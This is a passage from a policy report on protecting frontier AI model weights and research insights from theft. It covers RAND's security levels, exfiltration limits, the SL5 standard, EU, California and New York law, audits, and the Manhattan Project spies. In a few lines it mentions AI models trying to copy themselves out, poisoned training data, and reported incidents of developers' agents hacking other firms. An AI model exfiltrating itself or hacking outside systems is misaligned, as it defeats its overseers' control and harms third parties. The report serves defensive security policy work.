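A thief may not need the whole file. Quantising a model, as was done with Miqu, shrinks it with little loss of quality, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the file. The next table shows how much difference this assumption makes for a two-terabyte model.

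| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (2 terabytes) | Useful part (200 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the file a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file a year | 100 years | 10 years |

The last three rows use figures that RAND suggests. At SL3, RAND gives 1% a year as an example for researchers who run their own code on the weights. At SL4, its example is 5% a year for all of a protected site's network connections combined. The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month is looser for a model of this size, but it covers everything that leaves the isolated network, including drives and paper, and several people must approve each removal.

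RAND's experts had a "heated debate" over whether honest users could work within such limits. For a two-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year is 100 gigabytes. At about four bytes per token of text, that allows roughly 800 tokens a second, enough for 16 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. This is too little for a popular product but could support a small research group, particularly if most of the model's work stayed inside the site and only the conclusions came out.

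Keeping copies of a model at many sites weakens the protection. If ten sites each have their own 5% limit, an attacker inside all ten can copy a different tenth of the file from each and have all of it in two years instead of twenty. To prevent this, the developer would have to split one limit among all its sites, leaving each with a tenth of the capacity.

### The SL5 standard

A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is turning RAND's top level into a specification. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026, after nine months of workshops and research with security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The June version has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, staff security and the supply chain. The controls supplement a catalogue that the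 US government's standards institute maintains, so companies that already use the catalogue can see what they would have to add.

The task force wants developers to have the option of working at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, though it does not expect them to do so today. It wants them to be able to reach the level within six months of deciding to. Its main example is a company whose AI can do nearly all of the company's AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less by disconnecting the model from the internet.

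The design has two zones. Researchers work on an isolated network that may link several buildings through encrypted lines. "Weight enclaves" within that network contain the machines that train and run the protected models. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may develop code there interactively. When a model designs an experiment, computers outside the enclave run it. Hardware limits the data leaving each enclave, as in RAND's framework.

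Thiergart and colleagues begin with the measures that take longest, because an ordinary data centre built now would be hard to convert later. The buildings follow US government rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Windows and wireless devices are forbidden.

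Chips take years to design, so developers have to tell manufacturers what they need long before they buy. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. An attacker who controls that processor might get around the protection. Manufacturers don't promise that their hardware will resist someone who physically opens it. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks the weights.

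Staffing is the third part of the plan that takes a long time. The plan sorts employees into five tiers, and only those in the top tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, always in groups of at least two. A company needs time to interview these people and their references, and it may lose some who object to the monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop a state, and ask whether developers will need the government's help.

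The six-month target leaves time for a state to attack. An intelligence service that prepares for years can recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before the company switches to SL5, and may keep its access afterwards. The company could also finish its most valuable model before the six months are up. Early work on buildings and chips shortens the dangerous period, but a company that expects a state attack would do better to switch before it has the model the state wants.

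The draft also leaves open how companies would train one model across several sites. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers two terabytes a day moves as much data as a 185-megabit-per-second connection, but the data arrives only once a day. Machines that train a model together usually exchange results continually. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some forms of training might work with daily exchanges, but they call the idea speculative. If it fails, a developer at SL5 would have to do each large training run in one place.

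Training data from outside is also a risk, because it can contain hidden instructions or examples that sabotage a model, and nobody can reliably detect those made by a skilled attacker. The draft requires developers to hold such data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review whatever looks suspicious. It does not yet address a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems, although the isolation and the limit on outgoing data would also make that harder.

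### Hardware modules that hold the weights

An isolated network is poorly suited to serving customers. For models in public use, RAND proposed keeping the weights inside tamper-proof hardware that can run and adjust a model but has no function for reading out the weights. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, protect their digital keys in a similar way. They keep the keys in hardware security modules, which sign messages on request without releasing the keys.

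In July 2026, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked such a "secure weight module" eighth in importance among priorities for AI security, and confidential computing fourth. The two ideas overlap, but in RAND's version of the module, the sealed device holds the weights themselves, not only the key that decrypts them.

A module would shift attacks from people to equipment. A bribed administrator could not hand over the model file, because no administrator could read it, and a thief who stole the device would have to open it without setting off its defences. A module would also remove much of the extra risk of spreading a model over many sites, including other companies' data centres.

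In 2024 RAND knew of no working module of this kind. A frontier model takes up terabytes, far more than a cryptographic key, so a single model would need many modules that exchange data at high speed. Each exchange would need encryption, and a design flaw would affect every module at once. RAND also asked for a casing that meets "Security Level 6" of a US standard that has only four levels, a sign that the specification was provisional.

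Even if the module worked perfectly, customers could still distill the model by querying it through its API, and an attacker might learn something about the weights by repeatedly fine-tuning the model and studying the results. The module would therefore have to restrict fine-tuning, even though some customers and researchers need it.

### Why insights are harder to contain

None of this hardware protects what researchers know. A limit of 1 megabit a second delays the theft of weights for months, but a 200-character sentence describing an algorithmic insight gets through in less than two milliseconds.

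Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's framework to such knowledge after consulting 20 experts. They list 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, including looking over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of a researcher in conversation. The experts thought even amateurs could manage several of the attacks, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting former employees' carelessness.

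A competitor with chips, data and good engineers can use a stolen insight in every model it trains afterwards. Unlike a stolen model, an insight cannot be run, and it is of little use to anyone without those resources. Better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival with fewer chips has much to gain from stealing such methods.

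Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into compartments, so that one disloyal employee or one hacked laptop cannot reveal everything. At the second of their five levels, teams informally limit sensitive work to colleagues who need it. The third adds formal classifications, code names and separate confidentiality agreements. At the fourth, a company encrypts each compartment separately and may plant slightly different false details in documents to find out who leaked them. The fifth bans remote work and may require researchers to live on site.

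Compartments slow research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different teams. A specialist in training data who isn't allowed to know how the model learns from that data may repeat mistakes that a colleague has already made. An internal AI assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another, but restricting what it can see makes it less useful.

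The experts broadly agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Most experts from intelligence agencies considered these measures essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity considered them a poor use of money. OpenAI's experience with a hidden recorder partly supports the view of the intelligence experts, though soundproofing would not have stopped a device inside the room.

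A company can protect its weights and insights at different levels. It might aim for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights if it thinks thieves mostly want the weights. That would also save money, since most fourth-level measures for insights interfere with everyone's daily work.

### Where developers stand

Almost certainly, no developer has reached SL5. The chips on sale in 2026 lack features that the draft standard requires, and the task force's own target is at least two years away. Contributors to the draft include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. Their participation suggests that the companies take the threat seriously, but Thiergart and colleagues state that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and the draft commits neither company to spending anything.

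Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. It is more doubtful that they meet SL3. RAND's SL3 covers sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic's earlier safety policy did not, so the company could have followed its policy fully and still fallen short of SL3.

Hacktron's three researchers say they reached OpenAI's internal code repository in less than 72 hours. That is at most nine person-days, less than the several weeks of effort that RAND allows an attacker at SL2. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had help from an AI model and may have been unusually skilled. It also concerns access to code, and neither Hacktron nor Cathedral reported reaching model weights.

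The evidence is consistent with companies having most of SL2 and parts of SL3 in place around their weights, and weaker protection for everything else. Companies have good reason not to publish the details that would show which level they meet, because attackers could read them too. An independent auditor could examine the defences in private and publish only the level, which would give customers and governments more information than a company's own assurances.

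### Can any defence stop a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could seriously obstruct a leading state's top-priority operation. Their view is hardest to rebut for a model in daily use, because technicians have to repair the machines, suppliers have to deliver parts, and the chips have to decrypt the weights millions of times a day. A state with $1 billion and several years to spend needs to find only one way in. Several American intelligence agencies have lost closely guarded secrets, which is difficult to reconcile with the view of other experts in the study that SL3 would be enough against every attacker.

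RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. If a developer's defences can withstand a standard operation, a state has to use one of its top-priority operations to attack that developer, and so give up some other important target.

If a model is worth $5 billion to a state, a $10 million operation to steal it is worthwhile with a success rate above 0.2%, but a $1 billion operation needs a rate above 20%. RAND cautions that the real cost may be much lower than these figures, because the state can reuse hacking tools and networks of agents it has already paid for.

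Defences that only delay a theft can also be worthwhile. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not contain AI permanently, and the same is probably true of security. If free alternatives will match a model within four months, delaying its theft by six is almost as good as preventing it. The delay is worth less if the model would still be far ahead after six months, although defenders could use that time to fix software flaws that the model might help a thief exploit. Threats of retaliation can also discourage attackers, and the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence strategy as their top priority.

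Strong security slows research, and RAND's experts argued more about this tradeoff than about any technical question at SL4 and SL5. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought so small a number unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces can reduce the conflict, since researchers who can work without reading the weights lose little when the company restricts access to them. The effect of a ban on interactive programming is harder to reduce, because researchers do much of their work by trying something and looking at the result.

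A developer can compare the two losses in months. Let *s* be the fraction of its research speed that a security measure costs, *L* the lead in months that a theft would wipe out, and *d* the amount by which the measure reduces the annual chance of a theft. Judged only by its effect on the lead, the measure is worthwhile when

*d* × *L* > 12 × *s*.

A security measure that slows research by 5% sets a developer back 0.6 months a year. If the developer has a four-month lead, the measure must reduce the annual chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points to be worthwhile. With a one-year lead, 5 points are enough. Strong security therefore makes most sense for a developer that is far ahead, and a company in a close race may rationally do without it.

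That calculation leaves out the people a thief might harm with the stolen model. The developer would bear little of their loss but all of its own losses from slower research, including the customers it lost to less careful rivals. Left to themselves, companies will therefore tend to buy less security than the public needs, which is the strongest argument for legally requiring some of it.

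## Laws that require developers to protect their models

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to protect their most capable models. California has had a narrower law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European rules call for protection against specific kinds of attackers, while the two states mainly require developers to publish and follow a security plan. Congress has not passed a comparable law.

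### What a developer leaves out of its calculation

Suppose a security measure costs $100 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a theft by 5 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the measure saves it an average of $50 million a year, so the developer does not buy it. But if the thief would also do $4 billion of harm to other people, for instance through cyberattacks, the measure prevents an average of $250 million of damage a year, more than twice its cost. Let *d* be the reduction in the chance of theft, *L* the developer's loss, *H* the harm to others and *c* the cost of the measure. The developer buys the measure when *d* × *L* > *c*, but the public benefits whenever *d* × (*L* + *H*) > *c*.

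Lawsuits could in principle make the developer pay for *H*. But the victims would have to show that the attacker used the stolen model and that the developer had been careless. Even if they succeeded, a large enough attack could cost more than the company owns.

The case for a legal duty is strongest for models that could do serious damage if stolen, and the EU limits its duty to those models. The case is weaker when a rival steals a training method and sells a cheaper product, because part of the victim's loss is a gain for the rival's customers. The developer also already has a strong reason to prevent such theft, although widespread copying would discourage research.

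### The European duty and the attackers it covers

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act does not define "adequate". The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage, mentions accidental leaks and unauthorised releases as well as theft, so the duty extends to incidents like those involving LLaMA and Miqu.

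A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out the Act's requirements in more detail (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. RAND describes the outside attackers that SL3 should stop in almost exactly the same way.

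The goal must also cover insiders, including senior researchers, spies hired as staff, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. Anthropic's earlier safety policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. States are not named, but signatories must add "other expected threat actors" based on what their models can do, so a leading developer would struggle to justify leaving out foreign intelligence services. The developer makes that judgement itself, at least until the Commission challenges it.

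An appendix to the Code lists the security measures. A signatory keeps a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypts the weights, and limits how much data can leave through the interfaces that give access to them. It checks the backgrounds of staff and contractors who could gain access, and reviews who needs access at least every six months. It may use other measures that achieve the same objectives, and may phase measures in as its models improve. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". The European Commission accepted in its *General FAQ* that signatories might need time to put the security measures in place because the Code was new, but that justification is weaker after 17 months.

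Most of the Code's specific measures concern model weights. General precautions such as strong passwords and software updates also help protect algorithmic insights, but the Code has no separate list of measures for those insights. Cathedral's access to Anthropic's internal messages would therefore not clearly breach the Code, even if the messages contained valuable research.

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from such a model. But the commitment may therefore cover a model only briefly, since downloadable models catch up in about four months. The exemption is harder to apply to a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at one dangerous task.

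### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No leading Chinese developer is on the list, and Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The Act still binds companies that have not signed if they offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, but they must show in some other way that they protect their models adequately. Bertuzzi reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

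The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the impression that more than 30 companies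 received questions about security. According to Euractiv's more detailed account, those companies were asked about copyright, and only some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security.

These requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A company that ignores one receives a second, and can be fined if it ignores that too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their security practices. No fine has been reported so far.

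### Models that never reach the market

The EU's authority over unreleased models, which may be the most valuable to steal, is uncertain. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the Act has a structural gap because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and its obligations depend on a company placing a model on the market.

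However, Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, Recital 115 calls for protection along "the entire model lifecycle", and the Code specifically protects unreleased weights. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the European rules "arguably" cover internal use. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to recent incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked other firms. At least one of those agents ran on a model in internal testing.

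Even if the duty applies, the Commission might learn little about how a developer meets it. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and security by the time they place the model on the market. A company that used its best model only for its own research could delay that report indefinitely.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and report on them every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same text.

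Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard. A developer that promised only to stop amateurs could comply by keeping that promise.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Securing weights | "Adequate" protection, with measures listed in the Code | Publish a plan and follow it | Publish a plan and follow it |
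| Minimum level | For signatories, roughly RAND's SL3 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The Code and California's law differ in which thefts developers must report, as well as in the deadlines. The Code treats the theft of weights as a serious breach in itself, while California counts it as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model for a foreign government and no one was killed or injured, the developer might therefore have to report the theft to the EU within five days of discovering it, but not to California.

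The penalties also give developers very different incentives. In the earlier example, the developer needed another $50 million a year in expected benefit to justify the security measure. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue corresponds to about $67 billion a year, so a fine of 3% would be $2 billion. A 2.5% annual chance of that fine would be enough to justify the measure. A single $1 million penalty would not be enough even if it were certain.

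State law can still improve security by making voluntary promises enforceable. Before SB 53, a company that abandoned its safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer violates its own framework, and the developer must publish and justify any material change. The drawback is that a company with a vague and modest plan runs less legal risk than one with an ambitious plan.

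*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) matched passages from leading companies' public documents to the measures in the Code's third draft. Such a comparison can show how much of the Code companies had already promised to do, but not whether their defences would stop an attack.

### Bills before Congress

On 24 September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost a developer $91 million, so developers would have to take the law more seriously than California's. The law would do more to prevent theft if it fined developers for missing a required level of protection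 than if it fined them only for failing to publish a plan.

A second bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would affect security indirectly by protecting employees who report dangerous practices. Toner supports it because existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity. Those laws may not protect an engineer who reports that hundreds of colleagues can copy a model's weights, which is not necessarily illegal.

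If either bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Democrats, who include Schatz and Warner, will control both houses of the next Congress.

### Who could check compliance

The AI Office is the obvious inspector in Europe, but it is small. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and security is only part of their job. The EU's cybersecurity agency provides some support. The office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* However, source code does not show whether a data centre's guards check visitors or a former contractor's password still works.

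An open letter summarised by Uuk objects that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt also criticise the Act's reliance on self-regulation and the lack of public resources to enforce it in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Two of the three work for The Future Society, one of the groups behind the letter, so their criticism is not entirely independent of it.

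Outside auditors could do some of the checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts examine a company as a whole, including its information security, with access to confidential records and staff. They define four levels of assurance:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
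- AAL-2 involves more confidential access and less reliance on the company's word. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels measure confidence in the audit, while RAND's measure the strength of the defences. An auditor could therefore be very confident that a company's security was poor.

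A good security audit would test the defences directly. An auditor could place a decoy file among the weights, try to copy it to an ordinary laptop and time the security team's response. To check the register of stored copies, the auditor could search machines at random. If 2% of them held an unregistered copy, a search of 100 would find at least one about 87% of the time.

Auditors that companies choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a non-profit body to supervise the auditors under government-approved standards. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from such a market. An audit firm that served several developers would hold a list of their weaknesses, making it as attractive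 a target as any shared supplier.

Some US states may soon require audits. According to the commentary in 虎嗅网, annual third-party audits are among the tools in state legislation, and an Illinois law explicitly applies to model development. California requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

### Smaller developers as the weak point

SB 53 requires a published framework only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If large developers improve their security and a small company with a comparable model does not, thieves will choose the small company. Revenue can also be a very poor measure of the danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent AI. A company that kept to such a plan would stay below California's threshold however capable its model became, and might also escape the EU's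 rules by never placing the model on the market.

Small companies are least able to afford security. RAND's SL3 calls for at least two dozen security staff, who would cost nearly $10 million a year at an assumed $400,000 each. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it might ruin a start-up with 50 employees.

The Code handles this better than a revenue threshold does. Small companies may submit less detailed reports, but their security commitment depends on how capable their model is. A start-up does not have to meet that commitment if its model is weaker than a freely available one, but a start-up with a frontier model has to protect it as a large company would. It could rent protected facilities from a cloud company instead of building its own, although it would then have to trust that company.

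Suppliers are a larger omission. The laws place these duties on model developers, so a data supplier like Mercor has no comparable obligation. A developer can impose security terms by contract, but a supplier with many customers may refuse them.

### Secrecy that hides risks

Security rules encourage companies to disclose less and to share information with fewer employees. This makes theft harder, but fewer employees can then notice a danger, and outsiders have less evidence. A company could also cite security to withhold an embarrassing test result. OpenAI kept a 2023 intrusion into its systems from the public for more than a year.

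Toner argues that security and transparency conflict less than they seem to. The public mostly needs to know what a model can do, what goals its developer trains it to pursue, why the developer considers its precautions sufficient, and how far AI has automated the company's research. Little of this would help a competitor build the model. Thieves want training methods, data sets and weights, which the public doesn't need to see. The categories overlap in places, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might reveal which methods work.

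Toner distinguishes disclosure to the public, to the government and to an outside auditor, each suited to different information. Delaney and colleagues apply the same idea to insider threats. A public description of how a company watches its staff would help a dishonest employee avoid detection, so they recommend a confidential annex for regulators. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full report, except for anything that national security law forbids the company to share. If a public summary is needed to assess or reduce the risks, the company publishes one without sensitive details.

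Confidential reports create a new target, because the AI Office will hold descriptions of the defences of nearly every leading Western developer. One successful intrusion there could help an attacker against all of them. The Act requires officials to protect this information, but a legal duty does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. It would be safer for officials or auditors to read the most sensitive parts at the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. Toner adds that the risk of reporting should be compared with the present risk, since thieves can already try to steal the same information from the company.

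Confidential reporting also leaves the public dependent on officials for information, and those officials may prefer to stay silent if their own government uses the model for defence. Protected whistleblowers can partly remedy this, and the AI Office now has a secure channel for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

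### What governments could do for developers

A fair law would judge whether the developer had taken the required precautions. Fining a company merely because a leading state's intelligence service had stolen from it would be unreasonable, since some experts doubt that any defence could prevent this. Governments also know things about attackers that companies cannot find out themselves, such as which recruitment agency is a front or which software flaw a foreign service is using.

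Toner wants to strengthen the small voluntary programmes through which the NSA's AI Security Center and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already share such intelligence. Much of it is classified, so a warning may be useless unless someone at the company has a security clearance. She asks the Justice Department to make sure slow processing does not keep developers' staff from getting a clearance.

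Toner also proposes clarifying how far companies may vet and monitor their employees. State employment law may discourage intensive checks, while the European Code requires background checks for people who could access the model weights. A developer with offices in several countries could be sued under one country's laws for taking a precaution that another country requires. Toner wants any change to focus on people with access to the most sensitive secrets, because broad measures against immigrants would drive away researchers American developers depend on.

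## Would fewer AI projects mean less theft? The Manhattan Project comparison

Security laws and standards leave frontier AI development to several rival companies, each guarding its own secrets. Some writers want governments to merge this work into one national or international project, partly because they think a single project would be harder to steal from. They often cite the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. But Soviet spies infiltrated it and stole a bomb design.

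### The security case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the leading American labs would more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, perhaps under contracts like those between the Pentagon and Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. He argued that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project", because a private company probably can't protect its models once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. As of December 2026, the labs are still separate companies.

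A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and a government could give it guards, secure buildings and classified warnings about attackers. Harris and Harris (2025) argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* that even excellent defences would not be enough. The intelligence and special forces specialists they interviewed said the project would also need a counterintelligence team to look for spies and disrupt the foreign intelligence services behind them. A company has no legal power to disrupt those services.

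Harris and Harris call all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to their secrets. Lab insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If so, the lack of publicly confirmed thefts is very misleading, but the insiders are anonymous and the report gives no evidence that an outsider could check. Most of the specialists consulted, including some in government, thought officials would be bad at running a national project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore want the companies to do the research while the government supervises security.

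Other calls for centralisation have little to do with theft. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people at every mental task. Its specific proposals are long-term contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies. Congress could provide both without merging the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a project that several governments would run together.

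### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933. According to the British government history *What's the Context?* (2020), he received clearance in 1941 to work on Britain's atomic project. Late that year he offered his services to Soviet intelligence. MI5, the British security service, had concerns about his politics, but one of its officers thought Fuchs would struggle to meet communists in America. When British scientists joined the Manhattan Project in 1943, its director, General Leslie Groves, accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared them all.

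At the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, Fuchs worked on implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction starts. He gave his Soviet contacts detailed information on the bomb's design, and kept passing secrets after he returned to Britain in 1946.

Theodore Hall was a Harvard student when the project hired him at 18. He reached Los Alamos in January 1944, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, and contacted Soviet intelligence that November. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, describes his material on implosion as less detailed than Fuchs's but valuable as confirmation. With two independent sources, the Soviets could be more confident that neither was giving them false plans. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025)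 says the FBI checked the background of everyone on the project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. If so, the FBI either missed Hall's communism or did not consider it a reason to reject him.

According to the Nuclear Museum, American codebreakers discovered Fuchs's spying in August 1949, when they linked him to Soviet messages sent from New York in 1944. That same month the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a near-copy of the first American one. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and received a 14-year sentence. The FBI began pursuing Hall that April, but he admitted nothing under questioning. The government did not want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages, so it never charged him. The public learned of his spying only in the 1990s.

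A third spy at Los Alamos, the machinist David Greenglass, did not know about the other two, nor they about him. Investigators never identified several more of the project's spies. They did identify the chemist Clarence Hiskey, but he escaped punishment (Klehr and Haynes, *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*). Yet in their internal history of 1944, the project's officials credited "prompt action" with keeping any substantial amount of information from foreign spies (quoted in Aftergood 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). Their misplaced confidence is a reason to be wary of similar confidence among AI developers.

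### How much time the Soviet Union saved

OSTI estimates that without espionage, the first Soviet bomb test would have come at least 12 to 18 months later, in late 1950 or early 1951. The historian David Holloway estimates two to three years. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether the Soviets saved any time, because their scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, but he accepts that the spying spared them a great deal of uncertainty. In the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, John Earl Haynes says that the Soviets avoided the Americans' dead ends and built the bomb at a fraction of the cost. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so espionage probably saved the Soviets a year or more.

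The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence against centralisation than it first appears. No German or Japanese spy penetrated it. The Soviet Union succeeded mainly because many educated Americans and Britons sympathised with communism, and some of them volunteered to help it. OSTI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have prevented this. There is also no case of five rival bomb projects to compare it with, and such projects might have leaked even more. Only the project's management was centralised. The work was spread across Los Alamos, huge plants in Tennessee and Washington state, and university laboratories, and two more spies worked at a partner site in Canada.

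### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison works best for knowledge because, like the idea of implosion, an algorithmic insight is easy for a researcher to remember and pass on. Fuchs's case is also a warning for any international project, since every member would depend on the others' vetting.

The Manhattan Project comparison works less well for model weights. Soviet scientists had to understand the stolen design, build reactors to make plutonium, and manufacture and test a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them at once and run them without understanding how they work.

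Nuclear weapons also needed scarce material. The United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, but the stolen implosion design let the Soviets use plutonium, which they could make from poorer ore. The theft therefore weakened the control on materials. Similarly, a stolen method that halves the computing needed to train an AI model could make export controls on chips less effective. Chips are also easier to obtain than bomb material was, because a thief may already own enough, or can rent or smuggle more.

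Unlike atomic bombs, AI models are also sold to the public. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful AI model. Attackers can reach a released model over the internet, just as customers can. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect a model to the internet while ensuring that nobody can extract sensitive information from it. A national project could keep its best model offline, but it would lose the sales that help pay for such work. Harris and Harris note that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equivalent to almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget.

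Recruitment would be harder too. Staff at Los Alamos accepted isolation and constant surveillance during a world war. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that today's top engineers would join a start-up rather than move to rural North Dakota. By one measure, nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, and the government might be unable to give many of them security clearance. Nevo answers that only the small groups working directly on the most sensitive parts would need the strictest conditions.

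### A bigger prize for the thief

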